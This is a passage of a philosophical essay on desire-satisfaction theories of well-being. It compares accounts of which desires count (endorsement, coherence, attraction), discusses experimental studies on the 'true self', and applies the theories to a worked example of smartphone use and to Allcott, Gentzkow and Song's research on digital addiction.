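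If only harmful origins disqualify a desire, we need to say how the implant harmed Ruth. The surgeon wronged her, but that doesn't show that the recital does her no good. Saying that the implant harmed her by giving her a desire that isn't worth satisfying assumes what the account was supposed to explain. Heathwood likewise denies that an objectionable origin is enough to make a desire defective, as with the vacuum cleaner that cuts hair. In real life, someone like Ruth would probably also lose her peace of mind and some of her earlier interests. A desire theory can count those losses directly, without giving less weight to her love of music.

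### Desires shaped by deprivation

Many people's desires have adapted to deprivation. Amartya Sen argued that people such as hopeless beggars and dominated housewives may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so that a welfare measure based on satisfaction understates how badly off they are.

Suppose a girl wants to go to school with a strength of 8 and wants a garden with a strength of 3. Her family gives her the garden but keeps her at home, so her score is 3 − 8 = −5. Years later, she no longer wants to go to school, and her desire for the garden has grown to 5. Her score is now 5, although only her desires have changed.

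Philosophers disagree about whether satisfying her desire for the garden benefits her. Some think that it doesn't, because deprivation has corrupted the desire. Others think that it does and that her family has also treated her unjustly.

The second view is more plausible. If her desire for the garden has a weight of 0, then a neighbour who dug it up out of spite would take nothing of value from her, apart from any distress he caused. Reducing the weight also doesn't fix the problem Sen noticed. It lowers her score from 5 to 0, which is still higher than the −5 she had when she wanted to go to school. Restricting which of her present desires count can't add the schooling she missed to the sum.

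A desire theorist can measure this loss by comparing her life with the one she would have had otherwise. If she had both gone to school and had her garden, and her desires had kept their original strengths, she would have had 8 + 3 = 11 units. So keeping her at home left her 11 − 5 = 6 units worse off, even though she no longer minds. An informed-desire theorist might reach a similar result by asking what she would want if she knew what school was like.

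But the comparison doesn't always favour school. Suppose that school would also have given her an ambition of strength 12 to become a doctor, and that her society doesn't let women practise medicine. Her score would then have been 11 − 12 = −1, so the theory implies that she is better off at home with her garden. Some desire theorists may accept this, since an injustice doesn't always make its victim worse off. Others will take it as evidence that education is good for people whether or not they want it, which is a reason to prefer an objective list theory.

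Ahlin describes a harder case, in which a woman chooses to stay with a man who regularly abuses her. Some philosophers say her desire to stay can't be authentic, whatever its history, because nobody can authentically want to submit completely to someone else. But we don't need this claim to explain why she would be better off leaving. The abuse frustrates so many of her other desires that what she loses by staying could easily outweigh anything she gains from the man's company.

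Discounting every desire that has adapted to limited options would also exclude too much. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), Elizabeth Barnes warned against using adaptation as a reason to dismiss what disabled people say about their own lives. Someone who becomes deaf and comes to love poetry in sign language may have developed that love because other pleasures were no longer available, but this is no reason to think that the poetry benefits her less. Bruckner argued in the same year that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth acting on. Most people who once wanted to be astronauts have adapted to never becoming one, and it would be strange if they therefore benefited less from the work they do now.

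## Whether the intuitive verdicts can be trusted

The table compares each account's verdicts with intuition, on the assumption that getting what they want seems to benefit only three of the people: the man who is ashamed of his love, the woman who has just discovered the cello, and Rawls's grass counter, whose desire is the quirky one. The addict "with appeal" longs for her injections and enjoys them, but wishes she didn't want them. "Too much" means that the account wrongly counts the desire, and "too little" means that it wrongly excludes it.

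| Account | Radio Man | Addict, no appeal | Addict, with appeal | Love repudiated from shame | Sudden love of the cello | Self-supporting ritual | Quirky desire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order desires | Match | Match | Match | Too little | Match | Too much | Match |
| Value judgements | Match | Match | Match | Too little | Match | Match | Match |
| Policies and plans | Match | Match | Match | Too little | Too little | Too much | Match |
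| Coherence | Match | Match | Match | Match | Too little | Too much | Too little |
| Attraction | Match | Match | Too much | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| Seeing something good | Match | Match | Too much | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| Full information (Brandt) | Too much | Too much | Too much | Match | Match | Too much | Match |
| Autonomous origin | Too much | Match | Match | Too little | Match | Too much | Match |
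| Every desire counts | Too much | Too much | Too much | Match | Match | Too much | Match |

Some entries in the table depend on the assumptions that the cellist and the grass counter are glad to want what they want, and that the mother wants to keep her washing ritual only because she thinks it protects her children. Another assumption is that neither she nor Radio Man would object to how their compulsions arose.

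The accounts based on value judgements, attraction and seeing something as good each conflict with intuition in only one case, either the ashamed man or the addict who likes her drug. These two people are alike in whether they reject their desire and whether its object appeals to them, but our intuitions about them differ. They may differ in a way that no account has captured. One of the intuitions may also reflect something other than benefit, since many readers approve of love and disapprove of drugs.

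### Counting every desire

If intuitions about cases are unreliable, a desire theorist might give up looking for genuine desires and return to the simple sum, which counts every desire. *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires* calls theories of this kind "unrestricted" and notes that they face a wide variety of counterexamples. Mariqueo-Russell (2019), in *The problems of defective desires, dead sea apples, and intrinsically quirky desires*, defends an unrestricted theory against the three kinds of counterexample named in the title. A later thesis, *A defence of the desire theory of well-being* (2023), concludes that many arguments against desire theories fail, including the one that getting what we want does us no good if it leaves us disappointed.

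Heathwood thinks most counterexamples to the simple theory ignore the distinction behind his reply about the polluted river, between what is bad in itself and what is bad on balance. Something is bad in itself for you if, of two lives that are otherwise exactly alike, the one that contains it is worse. Something is bad on balance for you if, once its consequences are counted, your life would be worse with it than without it.

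Suppose a woman is addicted to an ordinary, damaging drug. On a typical day she satisfies a craving of strength 10. Because of the drug, she also misses work she cares about (6), lets down her friends (5) and feels ill when she wants to be well (3). Her total for the day is

10 − 6 − 5 − 3 = −4

If she had never become addicted, she would have had 6 + 5 + 3 = 14 units. Satisfying the craving adds 10 units to her day, but she is still 18 units worse off than that. Even with the craving, she would do better to resist it, because she would then have −10 + 6 + 5 + 3 = 4. The simple theory can therefore explain what is bad about most real addictions without denying that the craving is a genuine desire.

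Heathwood explains talk of inauthentic desires in the same way. He thinks a desire can conflict with someone's "true self" only in the sense that it conflicts with many of their other desires. If satisfying it means frustrating those, the sum already includes that loss.

Satisfying some desires seems bad even when nothing bad follows. Heathwood replies that we also judge lives by their virtue, dignity and achievement, and easily mistake a low score on one of these scales for low welfare. In an example from Feldman, a terrorist wants nothing more than to see children suffer, and he succeeds. The simple theory implies that things are going well for this man. Heathwood accepts this, and adds that we are outraged partly because someone so horrible is doing so well. He also imagines twins in a dentist's waiting room, one relishing the piped music while the other listens to Mozart on headphones.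 If both want and enjoy their music equally, the first may have worse taste, but it is hard to see why he is worse off.

The theory has more trouble with people who want to be badly off. Suppose a man has two frustrated desires of strength 3, so that his welfare is −6, and also wants, with strength 10, to have negative welfare. If this last desire is satisfied, his welfare rises to −6 + 10 = 4, which isn't negative, so the desire is frustrated. But if it is frustrated, his welfare is negative, so the desire is satisfied. Heathwood answers that this puzzle doesn't depend on any theory of welfare. The same contradiction arises if someone wants the total strength of their frustrated desires to exceed that of their satisfied ones, so everyone needs a solution, and a desire theorist can adopt whichever one works.

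None of these replies helps much with Radio Man. Turning on radios has no downside for him that could outweigh the supposed benefit. Heathwood says that the grass counter's activity merely lacks excellence, and one could say the same of Radio Man's. But Heathwood also points out that we would probably harm the grass counter by stopping him from doing what he loves, whereas Radio Man would not seem to lose anything if someone locked all the radios away.

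Heathwood also gets no help here from comparing the thirsty man's first few minutes after drinking with the same minutes spent thirsty. He lists three differences: an intense desire is satisfied, the man has some enjoyment, and an annoying thirst has gone. The comparison doesn't show which of these makes the man better off. We can test what satisfaction contributes by itself with Radio Man, who gets neither enjoyment nor relief. If two of his afternoons differ only in whether he wants a radio on and turns it on, neither seems better than the other.

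A defender could say that we are imagining Radio Man with more desires than Quinn gave him. Yu argues that desire theorists can answer two other objections by appealing to "hidden desires", which we can realistically suppose people have though the case descriptions omit them. Radio Man might want not to waste his time, and this frustrated desire might cancel out the satisfied one. But we can stipulate that he has time to spare and doesn't mind the interruption, and turning on the radio still seems to do nothing for him.

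So the unrestricted theory handles damaging addictions well, because the damage frustrates other desires. It does badly with compulsions that do no damage. (In 2005 Heathwood already thought the theory was probably false, but because of desires about remote events, such as Parfit's desire for the stranger's recovery.)

### Experiments on the true self

Psychologists and philosophers have tested related intuitions about which of a person's attitudes belong to the "true self", the person they are deep down. In the first study of *Value Judgments and the True Self*, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) told 130 participants about people who had changed in some way and asked whether each change reflected the true self, a "surface self" made up of things learned from society or others, or neither. Participants were more likely to attribute a change to the true self if it was for the better.

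*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) reports a preregistered repeat of this study with 803 Americans. Each participant read about four changes for the better, four for the worse and four neutral ones, such as a change in preference between cats and dogs. On average, they attributed 2.72 of the good changes to the true self, 2.14 of the bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones. The effect was clear but smaller than before. Partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in answers the type of change accounts for, was 0.20, compared with 0.39 in the original study.

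One of the changes Lee and Feldman asked about involved alcoholism. When someone gave it up, 267 of 408 participants (65 per cent) attributed the change to the true self, compared with 139 of 395 (35 per cent) when someone became an alcoholic.

Participants' own values also affected their answers. Newman and colleagues' second study, with 201 participants, used changes that liberals and conservatives would evaluate differently, such as becoming religious or ceasing to be sexist. When Lee and Feldman repeated this study, participants rated on a nine-point scale how far each change resulted from the person's true self emerging. Liberals gave changes in a liberal direction an average of 6.11 and changes in a conservative direction 4.89. Conservatives gave the liberal changes 5.57 and the conservative changes 6.63. This effect was much larger than in the original study, with a partial eta squared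 of 0.35 instead of 0.04.

The third study is the most relevant to the ashamed man. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) describes its design. Some participants read about a man who wanted to sleep with other men but believed on reflection that homosexuality was wrong. Others read about a man who felt a strong distaste for homosexuality but believed on reflection that it was acceptable. Liberals tended to count the accepting belief as part of the man's true self and exclude the condemning one, while conservatives did the opposite. If people identified the true self with reflection, they would have included both beliefs, and if they identified it with feeling, they would have included neither. Lee and Feldman didn't repeat this study, partly because religion is a sensitive and fast-changing topic in the United States.

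Philosophers may answer such questions differently from other people. A post on the blog Practical Ethics discusses a real man, Pierpont, who disapproved of his own homosexual urges because of what his church had taught him. According to Knobe, the public tends to think that the urges reveal who Pierpont really is, whereas most philosophers have thought that what people value and endorse defines them. It isn't obvious which group to trust. Philosophers have thought about the question for longer, but many of them learned to think about it by reading Frankfurt, which may have shaped their judgments.

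Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, uses three cases to argue against the usual explanation of our intuitions about addicts. In the first, Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and many people think the craving isn't part of her true self. In the second, she has a visceral aversion to heroin and wishes she didn't, because all her friends use it. She rejects the aversion just as she rejected the craving, but we don't see it as foreign to her. In the third, she longs to study one subject but thinks on reflection that she should study another, and we have no view about which is better. Knobe says most people then think the longing is closer to her true self than her considered judgement is. He concludes that the heroin craving seems foreign because we think heroin is bad, not because Sandra rejects the craving. The post gives no data for the three cases, so his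 claim about the third needs more support.

### How robust the finding is

*Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* reports the general tendency even among misanthropes and in three cultures that place more weight on people's ties to others. Critics have questioned how far the tendency extends across cultures, and Strohminger replies to several of them in *Nina Strohminger's response*. *Essential moral self remains unchallenged* (Feldman and Wong, 2025) reports a successful replication of a related finding, that people regard morality as an essential part of who someone is.

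In Lee and Feldman's study, 233 of 395 participants attributed a boss's change for the worse to the true self, but only 180 of 408 did so when the boss changed for the better. Participants also rated separately how far the change reflected the surface self, and good and bad changes scored almost the same, at 47.4 and 47.6 out of 100. So people don't simply treat whatever is bad in someone as superficial. The abruptness of the changes in the stories also confused some participants.

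Even so, the finding matters for the accounts in the table. Participants in the third study had the same information about the man's beliefs and desires, but they disagreed along political lines about which were truly his. Readers who feel sure that the ashamed man's love is really his, and that the addict's craving isn't really hers, may also be judging by their politics.

### From the true self to benefit

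But these participants weren't judging what benefits anyone. Someone can believe that an alcoholic's true self is sober and still think he gets some benefit from tonight's whisky. The experiments bear most directly on accounts of whether a desire is the person's own. They bear less on accounts of whether the person really wants the thing, because people can really want things that don't reflect their true selves.

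Newman, De Freitas and Knobe also tested judgements about valuing and happiness, which are closer to judgements about benefit. In one experiment, 54 students read about Jim, who in one version believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination. The other version swaps the belief and the pull. In both, he wishes the pull would stop. On a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement), students gave an average of 4.41 to the claim that Jim valued equality and 6.63 to the claim that he valued discrimination. They didn't differ significantly over how far his feelings or beliefs drew him each way, so they seem to have understood the stories. So even if the account appeals to what a person values, the reader's own values still influence its verdicts.

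In another experiment, 161 participants read about someone who felt good nearly all the time, rarely felt bad and was highly satisfied with life. Some versions described an admirable life, such as that of a nurse who helped patients, and others described a bad one, such as that of a nurse who poisoned them. Participants rated their agreement that the person was happy on a seven-point scale, averaging 6.25 for the good lives and 5.21 for the bad ones. The results suggest that participants suspected people leading bad lives of feeling differently deep down. So moral disapproval can lower people's estimates of how well someone is doing, even when the description says that the person feels good.

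However, 5.21 is well above the midpoint of 4. Even with examples as extreme as the murderous nurse, participants on average agreed that the people living badly were happy. This somewhat supports Heathwood's view that we can recognise that a terrible person is doing well. It also suggests a limit to how much moral disapproval can explain. Disapproval might make us underestimate what the addict gains from a drug she loves, but it can't easily explain why Radio Man seems to gain nothing, because there is nothing wrong with turning on radios.

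### Removing the distractions

The best way to check the verdicts is to change the cases so that nobody suffers side effects, there is nothing to approve or disapprove of, and the word "addict" doesn't appear. In Parfit's case, our disapproval of the first injection may also affect what we think of the woman's mornings.

Suppose instead that a woman recovers from a fever and is then strongly driven, every morning, to press a smooth pebble into her palm. It takes two seconds and does her no harm. Pressing the pebble doesn't appeal to her, and she feels no different afterwards. Doing it still seems to do her no good, so the verdict on the addict who doesn't find the drug appealing still holds.

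Suppose she looks forward to the pebble when she wakes and likes its coolness against her skin, though she would rather not have the habit. It no longer seems strange to say that the pebble makes her mornings a little better. If so, Heathwood's verdict on the attracted addict is more plausible than the table suggests, and the attraction account may have no mismatches left. The original intuition probably drew on what drugs usually do to people, and perhaps on the thought that somebody who needs an injection every morning can't be doing well.

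The verdict on the ashamed man also seems to hold when the desire is morally neutral. Suppose a man loves doing crosswords but has come to think he should spend his evenings on chess problems, and wishes he didn't want to do crosswords. Most people have no moral view about crosswords and chess, yet his evenings with a crossword still seem to do him some good, even though he disapproves of them. Readers' approval of love may make the original verdict feel more certain than it should, but the verdict doesn't depend on that approval.

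The cello case raises a similar worry, since readers may admire people who take up serious music late in life. But if the woman had fallen in love with the yo-yo instead, her first week with it would still seem good for her. In the handwashing case, we may be reacting to the hour a day the ritual takes or to the mother's distress. But if it took only a minute and didn't trouble her, it would still seem to add nothing to her welfare. If anything, our approval would make the ritual seem better for her, because she is trying to protect her children.

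The quirky desire is harder to judge. Counting blades of grass may seem so pointless that we can't believe anyone enjoys it, in which case we aren't imagining the man Rawls described. If we imagine him absorbed and delighted, he seems to benefit. But some people will still think he is wasting his life, and it is hard to tell whether they are judging his welfare or his achievements.

These revised verdicts are intuitions too, and other readers may not share them. An experiment could test them by varying three features of a daily habit: whether it appeals to the person, whether she wishes she didn't want it, and whether the description calls it an addiction to a drug or a fondness for a herbal tea. This gives eight versions, so a sample the size of Lee and Feldman's would provide about 100 participants for each. All versions would say that the habit has no costs or later effects. Participants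 would compare a day on which she wants the thing and gets it with an otherwise identical day on which she neither wants it nor gets it. They would say on which day she is better off and by how much. They would say separately whether the desire belongs to her true self and whether she is living as she should.

If intuitions about benefit depend on attraction, appeal should affect the answers a lot, and her wish not to want the tea should affect them little. If they depend on endorsement, that wish should lower the answers for both the tea and the drug. If moral disapproval explains the verdict on the addict who likes her drug, her injections should score lower than the tea even though the descriptions are otherwise identical.

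## How the choice of account changes assessments of human welfare

The choice of account can affect comparisons between ordinary lives, not only odd cases like Radio Man's. The accounts mostly count the same desires as genuine, but a difference over one strong desire can change which of two lives counts as better.

### Two possible years

Suppose Marta is deciding whether to swap her smartphone for a phone that only makes calls. Every night she watches short videos in bed. She enjoys them but wishes she didn't want to watch them. She also feels compelled to answer every work message within a minute. Answering doesn't appeal to her, but she is glad of the compulsion because it makes her good at her job. She wants to see her sister every week, to sleep well, and to finish translating her grandmother's letters. Last month she saw a juggler in the park, and now she longs to learn juggling, though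 it is unrelated to anything else she cares about.

If she keeps the smartphone, she will watch the videos and answer the messages, but she will sleep badly and never get round to the letters or the juggling. If she gives it up, the reverse will happen. She will see her sister either way. The table shows the weight of each desire under four accounts, and the last two rows show the weighted sums.

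| Desire | Strength | With smartphone | Without | Every desire counts | Endorsement | Coherence | Attraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch videos in bed | 12 | Satisfied | Frustrated | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| See her sister | 6 | Satisfied | Satisfied | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer messages at once | 4 | Satisfied | Frustrated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Translate the letters | 4 | Frustrated | Satisfied | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
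| Sleep well | 3 | Frustrated | Satisfied | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Learn to juggle | 2 | Frustrated | Satisfied | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Welfare with smartphone** | | | | 13 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| **Welfare without** | | | | −1 | 11 | 9 | 3 |

Endorsement here means that Marta wants to have the desire. The coherence column gives the videos no weight because they conflict with her sleep and her translating, while the messages fit her ambitions at work. The attraction column assumes that whatever appeals to Marta appeals to her exactly as strongly as it moves her.

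She should keep the smartphone according to the simple theory and the attraction account, and give it up according to the other two. The accounts disagree about the videos, the messages and the juggling, but only the videos affect the ranking. The year with the smartphone is better if the videos have full weight and worse if they have none, whatever weights we give the messages and the juggling. Counting satisfactions but not frustrations would halve the gaps between the years but not change any ranking.

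On the attraction account, which year is better for Marta also depends on how much the videos appeal to her. Suppose they move her with a force of 12 but appeal to her with a strength of only 7. The year with the smartphone is then worth 7 + 6 − 4 − 3 − 2 = 4, and the year without it −7 + 6 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 8. So someone could accept the attraction account, know everything about how Marta behaves, and still not know which year is better for her.

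### Thresholds and degrees

People rarely reject a desire completely. Suppose we score Marta's attitude to her desire for the videos from 0 (she entirely rejects it) to 1 (she entirely favours it). An all-or-nothing rule needs a cut-off, say 0.5. If she scores 0.49, the videos have no weight, and her two years are worth 1 and 11. If she scores 0.51, they have full weight, and the years are worth 13 and −1. A change in attitude too small for her to notice therefore adds 12 units to the first year and takes 12 from the second.

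A graded rule uses the score itself, g, as the weight. Welfare with the smartphone is then 12g + 1, and without it 11 − 12g. At a score of 0.49 the two years are worth 6.88 and 5.12, and at 0.51 they are worth 7.12 and 4.88. This small change seems much more sensible, because nothing important about her life changed between the two scores. The ranking still reverses at about 0.42, but the two years are almost equally good near that point, so a small error in measuring her attitude does little harm.

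Under a graded rule, faintly endorsed cravings can add up to a large total if they recur often. If Parfit's addict feels some faint approval of her craving, and we give the craving a weight of 0.05, her fifty years of injections contribute 182,500 × 0.05 = 9,125 units. A defender of the graded rule could keep the weight at 0 until endorsement reaches some minimum, then let it rise smoothly. This would exclude faintly endorsed cravings without creating a jump, but the defender would still have to explain why the weight starts to rise at that point.

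The attraction account needs grading less, because as the appeal of something fades, its contribution shrinks to nothing by itself.

### What choices show

Choices are good evidence of behavioural desires, since the strength of these desires depends on what a person would choose. But as Heathwood notes, this suggests that we can only rank these desires by strength, not measure how strong each one is.

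A ranking of desires is not enough to calculate the simple sum. If the strengths of Marta's desires, from the videos down to the juggling, were 8, 7, 6, 6, 5 and 4, she would make the same choice between any two of the six things as she does now. Yet the year with the smartphone would be worth 6 and the year without it 8, so the ranking of the two years would reverse even though every desire still counts in full. To rule out these strengths, we would have to offer her bundles of things or find out what she would pay for each.

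Choices are even weaker evidence of attraction, because people often choose what doesn't appeal to them. Heathwood thinks economists have preferred the behavioural sense of "want" partly because it makes welfare measurable, and he points out that being easy to measure doesn't make a theory true. We could ask Marta whether she looks forward to the videos and, while she watches, whether she is enjoying them. Both questions matter because Berridge and Robinson found that wanting can occur without liking.

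We need different questions to test for endorsement. If Marta says in the morning that she regrets watching videos last night, she may only regret being tired. We could ask whether she would still want to be rid of the desire to watch them if watching didn't keep her from sleeping. If she says no, the conflict is between two desires she endorses. Coherence is harder to test because we would need to know many of her attitudes and which of them support the others.

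Willingness to pay for self-restraint can also be ambiguous, though it seems more objective than what people say. If Marta pays for an app that blocks videos after ten, her payment shows that she wants to stop watching, but she may simply want to sleep. Payment can also mislead us about what benefits someone. The man who is ashamed of loving another man might pay for an app that blocks the other man's number. If we treated that payment as proof that a desire isn't genuine, we would have to classify his love with the addictions.

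### Defining welfare by choice

Economists face a version of this problem whenever people's choices conflict. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students who had been given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked to sell it back, while students who chose between a mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, so it is odd that their values differ so much, but the difference doesn't show which value is mistaken.

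Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to base welfare on choice without assuming that choices are consistent. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", such as when a person chooses or how the options are presented, which may affect a choice but don't count when a planner evaluates its result. One option is unambiguously better for a person than another if, roughly, she never chooses the second when the first is available. Where her choices conflict, the theory doesn't rank the two options.

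At noon, Marta would choose an early night, but at eleven she chooses the videos. The time of choosing is an ancillary condition, so on this theory neither option is unambiguously better. Bernheim and Rangel recognize that some people would trust the choice made in advance, because temptation hasn't distorted it, while others would trust the choice made in the moment, because that is when people properly appreciate a reward. They say choices alone can't settle which to trust. Marta could choose at noon which of her choices should count, but that would be another choice made in advance. Appealing to further choices about choices leads to a regress "with no logical stopping point", much like the one that troubled Frankfurt. Bernheim and Rangel's solution is to accept the ambiguity.

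Bernheim and Rangel allow us to set a choice aside as suspect if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look the wrong way, and nobody infers that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel extend this to addiction. They argue that repeated drug use disrupts a system in the brain that forecasts rewards, so when addicts see a cue such as a syringe, they choose on the basis of badly processed information. They conclude that we should be guided by what addicts choose when no cues are present.

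This may be right about many addicts, but it gives no reason to set aside Marta's choice of the videos, since she knows that she will enjoy them and be tired tomorrow. It also doesn't help with compulsions that never waver. If Radio Man would choose to turn on the radio at any time and under any description, Bernheim and Rangel's framework counts turning it on as unambiguously better for him. They could reply that they never claimed to explain what makes a life go well. In a later paper, Bernheim says that their framework defines welfare "directly in terms of choice rather than well-being or underlying objectives". It is then a theory of what a planner who respects choices should do, and whether turning on radios benefits Radio Man is a separate question.

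Infante and colleagues criticise a broader programme they call preference purification. Its supporters treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned perfectly. Infante and colleagues object that these supporters picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, without explaining how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

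"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" tests the idea that correcting people's reasoning would reveal their true preferences. It imagines SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a computer's memory, but is otherwise just like an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe is more likely to take the cream cake if it is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner might be too, because logic and information don't determine whether he should fancy a cake, even though he makes no errors of logic and lacks no information. If what he fancies depends on what catches his eye, he has no underlying purified preference to discover.

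This objection is strong against theories that appeal to what people would want if they were ideally rational, but it is less clear whether it applies to Bernheim and Rangel. Infante and colleagues say that discarding suspect choices purifies the data, but Bernheim and Rangel don't assume that the remaining choices will agree. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together rather than how the person reasons, and argues that this requires no inner agent. That may be right, but coherence doesn't tell us how to correct Marta's attitudes, because she could make them fit either by losing her taste for videos or by ceasing to mind it.

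Endorsement and attraction accounts don't need an inner rational agent either, because they rely on attitudes people already have. But those attitudes may also vary with the circumstances. If Marta wishes the desire away at noon and is content with it at eleven, someone using an endorsement account has to decide which attitude counts, just as an economist has to decide which choice counts.

### Digital Addiction

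In *Digital Addiction* (2021; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure how much of people's social media use comes from self-control problems. They recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and had them install an Android app that recorded their screen time. The experiment ran from March to July 2020, with a final sample of 1,933 people. It covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants initially used for an average of 153 minutes a day.

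Allcott and colleagues assigned two treatments at random. In the first, they paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which suggests that use is habit-forming.

In the second treatment, people could set daily time limits on their apps, which took effect the next day. They had no financial incentive to set limits, yet 78 per cent still had limits tight enough to restrict their use in the final weeks. The limits cut use by an average of 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

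The study estimates temptation with a model in which people value time on the apps differently beforehand and in the moment. In the moment, they act as if each hour were worth an extra amount, which measures the temptation. Since $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes, cutting it by a full hour would take about 2.50 ÷ (56/60) = $2.68 an hour. The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes in their first three weeks. If the limits removed all temptation, then temptation was worth 2.68 × (24.3/60) ≈ $1.09 an hour. Habit increases the effect of temptation over time, because using the apps today makes people want them more tomorrow. Allowing for this, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of daily use, or 48 minutes.

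The figure is limited because the participants volunteered during a pandemic, weren't representative of American adults, and received guidance in setting their limits. But the most important assumption here is about which preferences count. In this model, someone has a self-control problem by definition if she uses the apps more than she would have chosen in advance. The data show that her earlier and later preferences differ, but they can't establish that the earlier one is the better guide to her welfare.

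The assumption even determines whether limits are good or bad for people. Allcott and colleagues calculate that the excess use costs the average person about 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks. That is the loss as judged by the preference held in advance. If we judge by the preference held in the moment, the same simple model implies that there is no excess use, and that stopping people 24.3 minutes early costs them 22 cents a day. The data and the amount are the same, but the sign is reversed. (Allcott and colleagues also say that they can't do a full welfare analysis, because they don't know how past use affects people directly. After a longer break, people might have more peace of mind or miss their friends.)

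### Reading the same data differently

An endorsement account would come closest to the study's assumption, but it would look first at what participants said about their use. At the start, 42 per cent said they used their phones the right amount, and on this account their use seems to count in full. Those who said they used them too much wanted to cut down by 34 per cent on average. Since they wanted to keep about two-thirds of the time, this doesn't show that they reject their desire to use their phones. They may instead reject the desire that keeps them going for the last hour. The account therefore has to treat that as a separate desire or give the whole desire a graded weight.

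On an attraction account, it would matter whether people enjoy the minutes they want to cut. Two participants might set the same limit and be willing to pay the same to keep it. One loves the videos but needs to sleep, while the other flicks through them without pleasure and can't put the phone down. The study's model treats them alike, but on the attraction account the limit deprives only the first person of something good.

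The surveys contain only limited evidence about this. People who cut their use by nearly an hour a day reported no significant change in happiness or life satisfaction. A wider index of their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better. If they had greatly enjoyed the lost hour, one might expect them to have missed it more. But they may have enjoyed whatever they did instead, and an average can hide people who lost something they loved. Asking participants how much they enjoyed the last half hour of each evening would have helped.

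Habit formation also complicates the comparison of Marta's two years, because giving up the smartphone would probably weaken her desire for the videos. Suppose the desire's average strength over the year without them is 3 rather than 12. On the attraction account, that year is worth −3 + 6 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 12, which is better than the 9 she gets by keeping the smartphone. On the simple theory, it is worth 8, which is still less than the 13 she gets by keeping it. So even people who agree that the videos count in full need to know how quickly she would stop missing them.

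### Overriding people and manufacturing cravings

If a desire has a weight of 0, frustrating it does not in itself reduce the person's welfare. Interference can therefore look beneficial. Suppose Marta's husband gets rid of her smartphone without asking. On the endorsement account, her welfare for the year rises from 1 to 11.

But she probably also wants to run her own life, and she may well endorse that desire. Suppose that desire has a strength of 8. If she keeps her smartphone, she gets 1 + 8 = 9, and if her husband takes it, she gets 11 − 8 = 3. If she gives it up herself, she gets 11 + 8 = 19. So an account that excludes some desires need not favour interference if it counts the desire to decide for oneself. But this doesn't protect people who don't mind being overruled. Many would say that her husband has no right to take the phone even if she would be better off without it, and that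 view is consistent with every account of genuine desire.

Infante and colleagues warn that describing people's choices as mistakes can hide the fact that officials are overruling their desires. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate knows that she is overruling a real desire for something pleasant. Officials who disapprove of a desire can call it a mistake and say that they are only helping people get what they want by their own standards. Bernheim and Rangel accept some paternalism, for instance towards people with dementia, whose choices may nearly all be suspect. They would judge these people's welfare by the choices of similar people whose decision-making is sound. They require evidence that someone has failed to process information, which is a useful safeguard because officials' disapproval of a choice isn't evidence of such a failure.

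Counting every desire carries the opposite risk. Suppose the company behind the videos redesigns its app and raises the strength of Marta's desire from 12 to 20. On the simple theory, the year with the smartphone rises from 13 to 21, and the year without it falls from −1 to −9. As in Parfit's injection example, but on a commercial scale, the company appears to have benefited her by strengthening her desire. Its product also seems more valuable than before, partly because she would now be much worse off without it.

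On the attraction account, the result depends on what the redesign did. If autoplay only makes it harder to stop, the appeal is still 12 and her two years are still worth 9 and 3. If the videos now delight her more, she benefits, just as she would if a better cook made her meals. This distinction is sensible, but a company could still be credited with raising welfare by making people love whatever is cheapest to supply, much as deprivation can leave people content with little. On an endorsement account, the company gets that credit only if it also persuades Marta to approve of her new desire, which advertisers do try to do.

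Courts have begun to face similar questions. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. *Digital addiction*, a policy paper by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), proposes a way to distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones. A feature is addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. An engaging feature makes them want to allow themselves more time in future. Both kinds increase use, but Allcott and colleagues think that only the engaging kind improves well-being. They add that more research on the distinction would help policy and litigation.

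By this test, the feed that serves Marta her videos is addictive, while on the attraction account watching them does her some good. On both views, the feed could still harm her on balance if it makes her lose enough sleep. But the two views would differ on a feature that people enjoy with no ill effects and would vote against only because they think they ought to be reading.

The 2026 paper does not conclude that social media is bad for people overall. It puts the annual loss from overuse at about $20.3 billion across 254 million American users, but cites estimates that single platforms provide between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in value to consumers. Self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent, so a rule that suits the heavily affected group may annoy the other without helping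 it.

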